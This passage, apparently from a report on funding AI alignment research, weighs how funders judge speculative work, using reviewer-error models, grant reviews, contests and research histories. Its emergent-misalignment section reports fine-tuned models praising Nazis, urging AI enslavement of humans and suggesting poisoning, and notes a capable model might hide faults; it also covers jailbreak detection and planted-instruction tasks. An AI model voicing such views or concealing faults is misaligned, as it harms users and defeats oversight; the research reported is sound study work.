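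*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the EA Forum, criticises both kinds. It argues that many researchers do theory with little connection to real models. It says most of the others either do loosely related work and hope it will help, or develop techniques that will predictably fail on superhuman systems because people will no longer be able to supervise those systems reliably.

A funder who can't judge a piece of research may still be able to judge the person doing it. Carlsmith separates evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. For example, a reader who can't follow a string theory textbook can look at who wrote it and how. Karnofsky's advice to back trusted people evaluates the process, and it is most reliable when the person has already succeeded at the same kind of task. Yudkowsky doubts that brilliance in a field with quick feedback carries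 over to one without it, so a mathematics prize or a successful company may be weak evidence of someone's judgement in conceptual alignment research.

### Can a funder buy the judgement?

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argues that a rich person without expertise can't simply hire someone who has it. In 1774 a Dorset farmer, Benjamin Jesty, infected his wife and children with cowpox, a mild disease that dairy workers knew protected against smallpox. They survived later outbreaks unharmed. Louis XV of France died of smallpox the same year, despite having some of the most respected doctors in Europe. Even if the king had offered an enormous reward, Wentworth writes, he could not have told Jesty apart from the healers with worthless cures. *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* (Wentworth, 2020) makes the same point about Jeff Bezos, who can't buy a cure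 for cancer even though there is probably some way to spend a billion dollars that would produce one in five years.

The king's problem was recognising the right method. Jesty's was cheap and it worked. Louis XV could in principle have run a trial on volunteers, as one critic of Wentworth's argument pointed out, but he would have needed to know what a trial was and which of many possible cures to test.

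Wentworth (2022) gives a harder case in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. A medieval lord watches a foreign technician pour water through a heap of dung, then mix the product with coal and brimstone. One adviser warns that the powder will explode. Another says the ceremony lets people see distant places. The lord knows too little to tell which adviser is right, and listening to them debate doesn't help much. He could try the recipe himself, but then he would be mixing explosives on the advice of someone he has no reason to trust. Wentworth's point is that hiring advisers replaces the difficulty of judging the work with the difficulty of judging the advisers. A funder who can't tell when an adviser is wrong can't learn to choose better ones.

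Wentworth offers partial remedies. A funder can read several rival accounts, look at what each expert stands to gain, and spend time doing the work themselves. Judging which expert is right, for example by noticing which side leaves the other's best argument unanswered, is often easier than working out the answer from scratch.

People can also sometimes check a skill they lack. A colour-blind person can test whether a friend can tell a red ball from a green one, even if the balls look identical to the colour-blind person. They put the balls behind their back, either swap them or don't, then show them again and ask the friend whether they were swapped. A friend who was guessing would be right twenty times in a row less than once in a million attempts. A funder could similarly test a tool for finding hidden faults in AI models by paying one team to plant faults in a model and another to look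 for them with the tool.

Such a test covers only faults that somebody knows how to plant. Wentworth imagines asking an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The design works as promised, but nobody thinks to ask whether a buyer could easily turn it into a bomb. Leaded petrol also did what its makers wanted in the laboratory, and the damage appeared only after decades of large-scale use. A careful funder would have judged both projects successful.

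### Does money drift towards visible results?

Wentworth's most controversial claim is that funding has already pushed the field towards easy problems. *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) compares researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. Wentworth imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months trying to get a model to report what it knows, discovers how hard the problem is, rightly concludes that she is making no headway, and leaves for policy work. Bob spends the same months on AI debate and gets some small but tangible results. Funders can see those results, so they give him another grant.

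Funders can measure whether a researcher is making progress on a problem, but not how much that problem matters to humanity's survival. Over time, the field therefore fills with people like Bob, who work on easy problems, even though nobody is behaving foolishly. Wentworth admits that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones, but in his model the field would concentrate on them either way. He thinks the same selection happens inside companies, where an executive who wants to build powerful AI quickly will tend to adopt the views of whichever respected safety researcher seems most compatible with that goal.

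Staged funding would select for Bob even faster. It would also give Alice nothing for her most useful result, which was learning that her approach had failed.

Two reviewers made good criticisms of Wentworth's essay. One argued that much of what he calls looking under the streetlight is a sensible choice of problems people can make progress on, and that he was simply complaining that others did not share his taste for methods from physics. This reviewer added that in many fields most work is poor and a few people do good work anyway, so alignment need not be in unusual trouble. The other found his description of the field insightful, but thought researchers could do excellent work by following their curiosity without aiming directly at the whole problem.

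Yudkowsky goes further than Wentworth. He argued in 2022 that the field could not recognise real progress if it happened, that most of its researchers chose problems on which they could appear to succeed, and that an extra billion dollars would produce mostly noise that would drown out what little progress there was. Wentworth has made a similar prediction about very large government grants. In cancer research, he said, clinical trials eventually separate useful drugs from useless ones, however much bad work is also done. Alignment has no such trial, so he expects weak researchers who outnumber the good ones to set the standards for everyone.

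Machine learning is the obvious counterexample, since it is huge, gets a lot of public money and still advances. Its researchers can test most ideas within weeks, though, so it mainly supports the case for empirical alignment work. Wentworth also credits private funders with understanding the problem well enough to pick better projects. But some researchers who have dealt with those funders say grantmakers mostly rely on superficial markers and seldom examine the technical details.

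Wentworth argues that if developers can find and fix faults as they appear, humanity will probably survive, because companies have every reason to fix them. He concludes that philanthropists should fund work that would help if trial and error failed. A funder who agrees will choose projects whose results are the hardest to judge.

The argument holds only if extra money does little where trial and error works. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that it works and a 30 per cent chance that it doesn't. A grant that raises the chance of a good outcome by 1 percentage point in the easier case, where trial and error works, is worth 0.7 points overall. A grant aimed at the harder case would have to raise the chance there by more than about 2.3 points to be worth more. Someone who thinks careful empirical work could decide whether the easier case turns out well has reason to keep funding that work.

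### Is checking easier than producing?

Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is too pessimistic about evaluation. He argues that in almost every area of research and development, verifying good work is much easier than producing it. Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, bases his hopes for automated alignment research on the same principle. He accepts that peer review is noisy, but says it takes a small fraction of the time the research does.

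Some problems have solutions that are easier to check than to find, because someone has stated exactly what a solution must satisfy. A completed sudoku takes far less time to check than to solve, and a computer can check a formal proof that took a mathematician years to find. But an alignment paper can contain a correct proof and still be useless if the mathematics describes the wrong thing. Even when the proof is easy to check, deciding whether the theorem has any bearing on a real AI system takes conceptual work. Wentworth adds that in most fields people know what they want and look for a way to get it, whereas in alignment, working out what people want is a central part of the problem.

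The principle applies more strongly to finished work than to proposals. The reviewers at the National Institutes of Health were judging plans, so their modest record doesn't contradict Leike. A funder may be poor at predicting which of two ideas will succeed but still fairly good at telling which of two completed experiments is sound. This fits the venture model well for empirical work, because small first grants turn proposals into results, and the funder can do most of its judging on those results, which are easier to judge.

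Checking finished work doesn't solve the problem for conceptual research, where the finished product is another argument. It also doesn't help much when a result looks right but is wrong. If a checker catches nine errors in ten, the remaining errors are the ones that fool careful people, and researchers who build on those results may not discover the errors until they apply the work to a dangerous system.

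### Should funders expect good ideas to begin wrong?

Shimi argues that scientific progress comes from "productive mistakes", ideas that are wrong as they stand but capture part of the answer. This is a reason to fund many approaches without first deciding which is right. A reviewer looking for a clearly correct idea would have turned down most of his historical examples. Copernicus's Sun-centred system at first predicted the positions of the planets less well than the older one. Computer science grew out of an arid debate about the foundations of mathematics. Einstein drew on many unconvincing attempts by other physicists to reconcile mechanics with electromagnetism.

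Shimi goes through about half a dozen alignment agendas in this spirit. He doubts, for example, that anyone will build brain-like AI before other kinds, but he values the research for bringing in results from neuroscience. He wouldn't bet on any of the agendas as they stand, but would like more people working on all of them. He also rejects the question, popular among alignment researchers, of whose work they would most like to multiply by ten. Each researcher is good at extracting some kinds of evidence and soon exhausts them, so ten different researchers should find more than ten copies of the best one would.

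He expects most odd ideas to be worthless and doesn't propose funding everything. The researchers he praises all understand the basic difficulties, such as the way very different goals tend to give an AI reasons to gain power. Under his proposal, funders would only need to recognise whether a researcher understands the problem, which is much easier than recognising a solution.

A commenter on Shimi's essay accepts the aim of finding varied approaches but questions the historical evidence. Many great ideas once looked like garbage, but so did many bad ones, so a funder can learn from the great ones only by knowing what distinguished them at the time. The examples are also discoveries that turned out to solve some problem, while alignment funders need an answer to one particular problem. Nobody needed the debate about the foundations of mathematics to produce computers by a certain date. An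 alignment project that ends with a good result about something else counts as a failure.

Shimi grants that researchers have to solve the problem in the end, but he argues that they get there through odd ideas that people correct, adapt and mostly discard. That may be so, but this weakens the inference from history to how funders should spend. If one odd idea in a hundred eventually solves an important problem, and one in fifty of those problems is the one the funder cares about, the funder's chance per idea is 1 in 5,000. Researchers who aim at the problem from the start should do better than that, though nobody knows how much better. Shimi also warns that a funder who pushes directly for variety may get wild ideas from people who gave up careful thinking too early.

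Another commenter pointed out that the alignment problem might have no solution, as has been proved of some problems in mathematics. Funders who back only projects that assume success would never find this out. A few grants to people trying to prove that an approach can't work would cost little, and a proof is one of the few conceptual results that others can check.

### When a high score means little

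A simple model helps show how much bad judgement matters. Suppose a reviewer's score for a proposal equals its true value plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Typically, half of any advantage in score is then real, so a proposal that scores 20 points above average is worth about 10 points more than average. The funder can correct for this and still choose the highest-scoring proposals.

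Fat-tailed errors are much more damaging. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes unreliable when people select hard for it. Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas's 2023 post "When Is Goodhart Catastrophic?" works out when this effect is severe, also assuming that value and error are independent. If errors have a thin tail, selecting for higher scores keeps finding more valuable items. If errors have a fat tail, and the tail of value is thin enough by comparison, the average value of the top-scoring items falls back towards the average of all items. This happens because an extreme score nearly always comes from either an extreme value or an extreme error, and extreme errors are then far more common.

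In the table below, true value and the errors that raise scores both follow power laws with a minimum of 1, which makes this easy to calculate. True value has a tail index of 2, and so an average of 2. Each figure is the rough share of very high scores that come from very valuable proposals.

| Score above | Error tail index 3 (thinner than value) | Error tail index 2 (the same) | Error tail index 1.3 (fatter) |
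|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 50% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 50% | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 50% | 0.2% |

In the last column, the higher a proposal scores, the more likely it is to be a mistake. The scores are still useful to a hits-based funder, because the few real successes among the high-scoring proposals are so large. Proposals scoring above 100 are worth about 10 on average, and those scoring above 10,000 are worth about 34, compared with 2 for a proposal chosen at random. But a funder who took the scores at face value would expect averages of at least 100 and 10,000.

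If the tail index of value were 3 instead of 2, even that advantage would disappear. Proposals scoring above 10,000 would be worth 1.5 on average, the same as proposals overall. For power laws, this happens when the tail index of value exceeds that of error by more than 1. Fat tails in the value of research therefore offset some of the harm from a funder's bad judgement, but nobody has measured either tail in alignment.

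Large errors are easy to make in this field. A reviewer who accepts a false assumption may credit a project with solving the whole problem when it solves none of it. Estimates that multiply several guesses are also prone to large errors, because the errors multiply too. Averaging several reviewers' estimates doesn't help much if one is wildly wrong, because it will dominate the average. Using the median removes the influence of a wild estimate, but it also removes the influence of a lone reviewer who has correctly spotted a hit.

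### Strong, weak and biased reviewers

Many funding decisions are yes or no. Suppose a funder receives 1,000 proposals, 10 of which would become hits, and offers $200,000 to each proposal that the reviewers flag. Strong reviewers flag 80 per cent of the hits and 5 per cent of the rest. Weak reviewers flag 30 per cent of the hits and 20 per cent of the rest. The table also includes a biased panel, which flags 20 per cent of the rest but only 10 per cent of the hits, because hits look strange or have little to show.

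| Reviewers | Hits flagged | Other proposals flagged | Hits among all flagged | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fund everything) | 10 | 990 | 1% | $20 million |
| Strong | 8 | 49.5 | 13.9% | $1.4 million |
| Weak | 3 | 198 | 1.5% | $13.4 million |
| Biased against hits | 1 | 198 | 0.5% | $39.8 million |

Screening is well worth its cost if reviewers are strong. The funder pays for about 58 projects, gets eight of the ten hits, and can afford to give each project far more than $200,000. More than six out of seven grants still fail, so even with excellent judgement the portfolio would look like a venture fund's.

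Weak reviewers raise the hit rate by only half and reject seven hits in ten. A funder with weak reviewers should spend little on review, reject only clearly hopeless proposals, and spread the grants over different assumptions. Choosing at random would give nearly the same hit rate. With biased reviewers, choosing at random from all 1,000 proposals would do twice as well as the panel. Wentworth's account of Alice and Bob implies that alignment funders are in this position, at least for the hardest problems. If Christiano and Leike are right, funders are closer to having strong reviewers, at least once there are results to judge.

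The hit rate depends on how many times more likely reviewers are to flag a hit than a dud. That ratio is 16 for the strong reviewers and 1.5 for the weak ones. The ratios multiply when reviews are independent, so seven favourable reviews from weak reviewers are slightly stronger evidence than one from a strong reviewer (1.5 to the seventh power is about 17). However, a funder who insisted on seven favourable reviews would reject almost every hit, because a hit has only about a 1 in 4,600 chance of getting all seven. Funding the proposals with the most favourable reviews would work better, but even this fails if the reviewers share a mistaken assumption, because their opinions are then no longer independent.

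The same figures apply to follow-on money. In the earlier $20 million example, 2 per cent of ideas were sound, and the funder made fifty first grants and kept enough money to develop five of them. If the judges at that second stage are as good as the strong reviewers, a sound idea has about an 80 per cent chance of reaching the final five, and the funder has about a 55 per cent chance of at least one hit. If they are as poor as the weak reviewers, those chances fall to about 15 and 14 per cent. Skipping the first grants and fully funding ten ideas at random would give an 18 per cent chance of at least one hit.

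Staged funding therefore suits empirical projects, where a first grant can produce results that other teams can check. For conceptual projects, a funder who can't tell good early work from bad would do better to make fewer grants, based on different assumptions and each large enough to fund an idea until someone can test it. Renewing only the projects that look promising after a year would waste the money spent on the first grants.

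## What have past bets on alignment research returned?

Some of the first small, speculative grants in AI safety are now old enough to judge, but few people have evaluated them. The public record is mainly one outside review of a fund's grants, one foundation's check on its own forecasts, a few contests and the histories of individual ideas.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's early grants

The Long-Term Future Fund supports work on risks to humanity's long-term future, including risks from AI. In 2018 new managers took over and began making more grants, most of them more speculative than earlier ones. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), one round gave $875,150 to 21 grantees. The managers had reopened applications for that round after an unexpected donation of about $715,000.

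Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, checked the outcomes of grants from that round and the previous one, at least two years after the fund made them. He searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each grantee and judged what he found against the grant's purpose. He kept the searches brief and worked mostly alone.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
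| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 per cent, did at least as well as expected, but they received only 41 per cent of the money. Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40 per cent. Any figure is uncertain because there was little information on six of the grants, and if all six succeeded, the rate would be 74 per cent. When Sempere followed up on some of the grants, some of the quiet grantees seemed to have produced work but had not published it or had put it where it was hard to find.

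The categories compare each grant with what Sempere expected of it, so they can't show how unequal the grants were in value. A modest project that did what was expected counts as a success, and the highest rating a breakthrough could get is "more successful than expected". The table would look the same even if one of the six grants in that category were worth more than the other 22 grants combined, as the venture model predicts.

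Sempere's public example from the top category is a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about alignment. Average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000 after the grant. Sempere wrote that the grant's value depended on whether the videos produced researchers, donors or wider social change, which was still uncertain and hard to measure. His other example, $50,000 for a community centre in Moscow, did as well as expected because the centre survived and became financially independent. Neither grant paid for alignment research, so the review covers a mixed portfolio.

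Grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed did significantly better. Sempere suggested that people might first pursue an idea for free, then get paid once they have shown they can do it. The first test of the idea would cost the funder nothing, but only people who could afford to work unpaid would take this route.

Sempere kept his notes on individual grantees private because a bad public verdict could hurt people who had taken reasonable risks, so nobody else can check most of these judgements. He also left out five further grants, worth $195,000, because of conflicts of interest. He was surprised that neither the fund nor any large donor had already done a similar review.

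### How well a foundation predicted its own grants

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, invites its staff to attach predictions to the grants they recommend. For example, a staff member might give a 75 per cent chance that a trusted expert will think the grantee's work "very good" after two years. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that by March 2022 staff had made 2,850 predictions across all the foundation's causes, including animal welfare and vaccines as well as AI. Of these, 1,345 had come due, and staff had marked 743 as true or false.

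The staff were reasonably well calibrated, meaning events they considered 30 per cent likely happened about 30 per cent of the time. They were overconfident about events they considered more than 90 per cent likely, slightly more than half of which happened, but that finding rests on only eight predictions.

The Brier score also measures how well forecasters separate events that happen from those that don't. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Perfect forecasts score 0, and always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217. They separated events about as well as a forecaster who sorts predictions into two equal piles, with 69 per cent coming true in one and 31 per cent in the other.

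Even this modest result may overstate how well staff forecast, because the person who made a prediction usually scored it too. Staff had also not yet scored 487 of the predictions that were due, more than a third, and had marked another 115 as "not assessed". But they made most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes and might do better with more effort.

A foundation could also score well on this measure while being very bad at estimating the chance of a hit. Suppose a grantmaker estimates that each of its many grants has a 2 per cent chance of a hit, when the true chance is 1 per cent. It has overestimated the expected value of every grant by a factor of two, but its average Brier score will be 0.0100, only slightly worse than the 0.0099 that a perfectly informed forecaster would get. The typical prediction concerned milestones such as hiring staff within six months, and a grantee can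 meet all its milestones without producing anything important.

### An attempt to count the hits

Peter Hurford's *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed a more direct test. He worried that hits-based giving with poor selection might amount to giving at random, and that its famous successes might reflect survivorship bias (judging a strategy only by the cases that succeeded). He suggested taking the ten biggest foundations of 1975 to 2000, adding up the value of their greatest successes and dividing by their total spending. If the result roughly matched the return from giving cash to poor people, he would be convinced.

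Hurford offered $1,500 to anyone who would do the research, and raised it to $2,000 when he and a colleague estimated it would take 70 hours. By March 2017 he had a volunteer and a detailed plan to compare forty grants, half from foundations that took risks and half from ones that preferred proven methods. He and his colleague would rate the grants without knowing which foundation had made them. He dropped the project that August. Most foundations had no public digital record of their grants, and the ones that did usually went back only to about 2000.

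The plan would also have missed any small first grant that grew into a hit, because it drew only from each foundation's ten largest grants.

### MATS and the missing failures

The best-known success in funding AI safety, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), began with a $250,000 grant to a summer programme that some students affiliated with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative were running as a side project. Coefficient Giving made the grant in 2019, according to an account by its head, Alexander Berger, quoted in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026). The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people, admits 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, and says that more than 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

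Berger chose MATS as an example because it grew. Hazell, who worked at Coefficient for two and a half years, says he saw several small, speculative grants lead to organisations that are now central to the field. He adds that many of the most impressive successes are too sensitive to describe. Neither he nor Berger says how many similar grants failed, and Hazell was writing to persuade people to become grantmakers.

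Knowing the total number of grants would help more in judging the grantmakers' skill than in judging whether the grants were worthwhile. A hundred grants of $250,000 would cost $25 million, about 6 per cent of what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025. If MATS is worth more than that, the strategy would have been worthwhile even if the other 99 grants had failed completely. But if Coefficient found MATS among four such grants, its staff were probably good at choosing, whereas finding it among 400 would suggest they were lucky. A list of successes also leaves out grants that did harm, as some people believe Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI did.

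MATS's own figures should also be discounted somewhat. The first $250,000 can't have paid for a programme of its present size, so the credit for its success should go to a series of grants. MATS also rejects more than nine in ten applicants, so it may be selecting people who would have entered the field anyway. If that is true of half its alumni, the programme has added half as many researchers as its figures suggest.

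Like a start-up, MATS gave its funders early evidence of progress. After each cohort, they could see whether more people were applying and whether alumni were finding jobs in the field. Research agendas rarely produce evidence that clear, so the success of staged funding for MATS only weakly supports using it on new framings.

### Two contests

Contests are a better test of many small bets because the organisers know how many entries they received, including the ones that failed.

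In January and February 2022, Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for ideas on "eliciting latent knowledge". Suppose an AI predicts what a security camera will show in a room containing a diamond. A thief could take the diamond and feed the camera a false picture, and the AI's internal state might contain the information that the diamond is gone. ARC wanted a way to train a "reporter" that answers questions using that information. But a reporter that only works out what a person watching the camera would believe gives the same answers in every case that people can check, so training on those cases can't distinguish the two reporters.

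According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. An entry won a prize if it overcame all of ARC's published counterexamples, each an imaginary AI on which some method would fail. ARC then described new counterexamples to the main types of entry. For instance, Sam Marks proposed penalising a reporter whose answers changed abruptly when the world changed only slightly. ARC replied that an AI might represent the world as a set of sentences, where the small change of inserting the word "not" reverses the meaning.

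The organisers were impressed by the quality of the entries but surprised by how similar they were. Most explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and about half the winners proposed versions of one idea, training the reporter to be useful to another AI. The contest therefore produced far fewer than 197 independent attempts.

ARC may still have got what it wanted. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* explains that the contest existed mostly to find potential employees for ARC, which was then about a year old and had only two members, Christiano and Mark Xu. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* announced $70,000 in prizes for eight of the first 25 entrants, including $20,000 for Marks. In 2025 he was still working on closely related questions, and he gave the difficulty of separating what an AI thinks is true from what it thinks a person believes as an example of a problem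 that interpretability might solve. He might well have ended up working on these questions without the prize.

The Inverse Scaling Prize asked for something much easier to check. Language models usually improve as they get larger, and the organisers wanted tasks on which they get worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the results. Each entry included at least 300 test questions and charts showing how models of different sizes had performed on them. The organisers ran the questions on Anthropic and DeepMind models that entrants could not have used, and hired people to check the answers to the winning tasks.

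The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse, received 99 entries over two rounds and awarded eleven prizes of $5,000, the lowest category. One winner, Memo Trap, asked models to write a phrase that began like a famous quotation but ended differently, and larger models were more likely to write the original ending instead. Nobody won any of the five $20,000 prizes or the $100,000 grand prize, mainly because the entries didn't show convincingly that the failures would matter in the real world, which was still a matter of opinion even after testing had confirmed them.

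The effect proved less lasting than the testing suggested. When researchers tried the eleven tasks on Google's larger PaLM models, performance on seven of them began to improve again at the largest sizes. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) cautioned that this did not mean the tasks were solved, since the largest model often did no better than the smallest. On the task that tested whether a model would follow instructions planted in its input, models improved with size and then got worse. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that trends in smaller models are a less reliable guide to larger ones than people had thought. These models are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the conclusion still matters to anyone judging an alignment method by its results on current systems.

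No entry in either contest was a breakthrough by the organisers' standards. If each of the 296 entries had been an independent attempt with a 1 per cent chance of a breakthrough, the chance of getting none would have been only 5 per cent. However, the entries were not independent, and most were probably days or weeks of work, so the result is weak evidence about the chances of a project with a $200,000 grant. It does suggest that many quick attempts can't make up for a lack of deeper ones.

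People may also lose interest. The AI Alignment Prize ran from 2017 to 2019 and received 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries in its four rounds, according to LessWrong. Its organisers blamed the prize's lack of prestige and the demands on their own time.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders show how experts' views of an idea can change within a few years. When a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which seldom have a clear meaning individually. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each list as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped each item, or "feature", would correspond to a concept the model uses, so that people could read the model's thinking.

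Some of the early work on sparse autoencoders came out of the small bets described above. A participant in the discussion with Marks recalled that "Hoagy" was working on them at MATS in 2023, meaning Hoagy Cunningham, who had won a prize in ARC's contest. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says that they soon became the "hot topic" of research into the inner mechanisms of models, but that few studies had compared them rigorously with standard methods. *EIS XIII*, a critique of Anthropic's work published in May 2024, at the height of the enthusiasm, complained that the company had yet to show that its sparse autoencoders were more useful in practice than simpler tools.

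In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who had invested heavily in the method, compared it with a linear probe, a simpler method that fits a weighted sum of the activations to labelled examples. The task was to detect users asking a model for help with something harmful, including those who disguised the request with a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get round the model's safety training. The researchers trained both methods on some kinds of jailbreak and tested them on others. They expected a detector that relied on a few meaningful features to cope better with unfamiliar prompts than a probe that could pick up accidental patterns.

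Instead, the linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector using one autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. One using about twenty could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on new kinds of prompt. Adapting the autoencoder to chat data closed only about half the gap. The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority and suggested that the field had over-invested in them. However, the method had helped them find accidental patterns in their own data, and they thought it would remain useful for exploring puzzling behaviour.

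Marks objected that the test could not settle the matter, because even a perfect dictionary of a model's concepts might not beat a probe trained to detect one particular thing. He thought the result showed a limit of interpretability in general. Another commenter noted that sparse autoencoders are appealing because they might reveal concepts nobody has thought to look for, whereas a linear probe needs examples of a concept people have already defined. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the decision also rested on several failed applications and a list of known defects. He argued that if the method were as good as people had hoped, it should not be so hard to find good uses for it.

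Other studies strengthened the case against the original hopes. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders even at spotting accidental patterns and poor data. Two of its five authors also worked on the DeepMind study, so the two studies are not entirely independent. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026) tested common scores for judging whether features are meaningful. In many settings, autoencoders got similar scores on trained language models and on networks with randomly set numbers, which can't contain learned concepts.

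A funder relying on those scores in 2024 would have seen steady progress and could have justified a large second grant. The critics were asking for the right evidence by May 2024, but enthusiasts far outnumbered them, and a funder would have had to choose between the two groups.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment became prominent through an experiment at Truthful AI, a small non-profit. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), researchers there further trained GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, none of them labelled as unsafe. The retrained GPT-4o wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also praised Nazis, said that AIs should enslave humans, and recommended antifreeze to someone who was tired of her husband. It gave such answers to 20 per cent of a selected set of questions and 5.9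 per cent of a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did.

The researchers found emergent misalignment by accident while studying whether models can describe their own behaviour, including whether a model that writes insecure code can report that it does. *Finding Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, 2025) explains that the experiment was on a list of failures because OpenAI's automatic check had rejected the training file. Betley tried again while strengthening a paper that was already good enough to publish. He removed the most suspicious examples until the file passed, then happened to ask the model how well aligned it was with human values. It gave itself a surprisingly low rating. His colleague Anna Sztyber suggested asking for a napalm recipe, which the model refused to give. But when they asked for its thoughts on humans and AIs, one of its answers was clearly malicious.

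Betley thinks the team was very lucky to find the effect. It is very weak with 2,000 examples instead of 6,000, so a slightly stricter check by OpenAI would probably have hidden it. The published version of the question about humans and AIs produces a malicious answer only about 5 per cent of the time, so someone who asked it ten times would have about a 40 per cent chance of seeing one. He wonders how many other researchers have come close to something important and missed it.

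Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), an article on an anonymous website, mentions a pre-registered survey of AI safety experts under the heading "The Expert Prediction Failure". It says the survey took place before the experiments. The survey can't have preceded the first experiment, because the discovery was an accident, but researchers could have asked experts to guess the result before publishing it. The website is weak evidence that experts failed to predict the result, but Betley did not expect it either and says most people agree it was very surprising.

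Other teams confirmed and extended the finding. By June 2025, four months after the first paper, researchers at Imperial College London had found the same effect in models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice on extreme sports, with malicious answers as much as 40 per cent of the time. The same month, OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reported it in several more settings. The OpenAI team used sparse autoencoders to compare a model's activations before and after the extra training, and found features corresponding to "misaligned personas". One of these, a toxic persona, could predict whether a model would misbehave. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore the model's alignment.

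Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations before the extra training partly predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions will be afterwards. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used sparse autoencoders on four openly available models. By strengthening individual features, they made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. They also returned misbehaving models almost to normal, and traced the features to web pages with stories about villains and domination. In October, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reported that three models, each trained on a different one of the three kinds of bad advice, gave misaligned answers 27 to 35 per cent of the time.

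These studies also strengthen the case for sparse autoencoders, which proved useful for exploring a puzzling behaviour, as the DeepMind team had predicted. But this is much less than the complete account of a model's concepts that many enthusiasts had hoped for.

The value of the discovery is still unclear. Maarten Buyl, a computer scientist at Ghent University who was not involved, told Quanta Magazine that it was clear evidence of a problem nobody can solve, and that existing alignment methods are superficial. Sara Hooker, who leads a research lab at the AI company Cohere, thought the discovery would help developers find more reliable methods. OpenAI's quick repair supports Hooker's view, but it works on a fault that people can see, and a more capable model might hide its faults.

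No funder could have chosen this project in advance, because nobody had proposed it. The discovery came from able people who had time to return to a failed experiment and investigate a strange answer. Anyone reviewing that experiment in October 2024 would have found a rejected file and no results.

### How many hits can anyone identify?

Emergent misalignment is the only clear research hit in this record, if a hit is an unexpected result that independent teams confirmed and built on. It took about four months after publication to recognise it as one. Its effect on the safety of AI systems may take years to judge, so a funder who counts only reductions in risk can't yet call it a hit.

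MATS is a second hit if Coefficient Giving's account is right. Its growth is easy to verify, but its value depends on what its alumni achieve and how many would have done the same work without it. Seven years after the first grant, its strongest endorsements come from its funder and a former employee of that funder.

Many researchers would have called sparse autoencoders a hit in 2024, and some of the same people would have called the method a disappointment in 2025. In 2026 it is a useful tool with known defects. Three years was enough to rule out the largest claims about it, and it took a team that had invested heavily in the method to run a convincing test.

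Nobody can calculate a hit rate from these cases, because there is no record of how many similar projects people tried and abandoned. The two contests and the review of the Long-Term Future Fund do record the number of attempts, but none of the three identifies a hit. ARC's contest is the closest of these bets to the conceptual research that advocates of unusual framings most want to fund, and ARC could judge its entries only by argument.

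## Can a failed bet cost more than the money put in?

Most failures in the record so far, such as projects that published nothing and contests without a breakthrough, seem to have cost their funders only money and time. The fourth premise of the venture argument is that a failure can never cost more than that. The law guarantees this for investors, but people who fund research for the public good have no such guarantee.

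### Limited liability

Suppose an investor puts $1 million into a chemical company that later poisons a river and does $500 million of damage. The company goes bankrupt and the investor loses $1 million, the same amount as if the money had gone into an app that nobody wanted. Shareholders have *limited liability*, so the rest of the loss falls on the people who live by the river and on the company's creditors.

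A foundation that had given the $1 million as a grant probably wouldn't have to pay for the river either. But it gave the money to do good, so it has to count the $500 million when it judges the grant.

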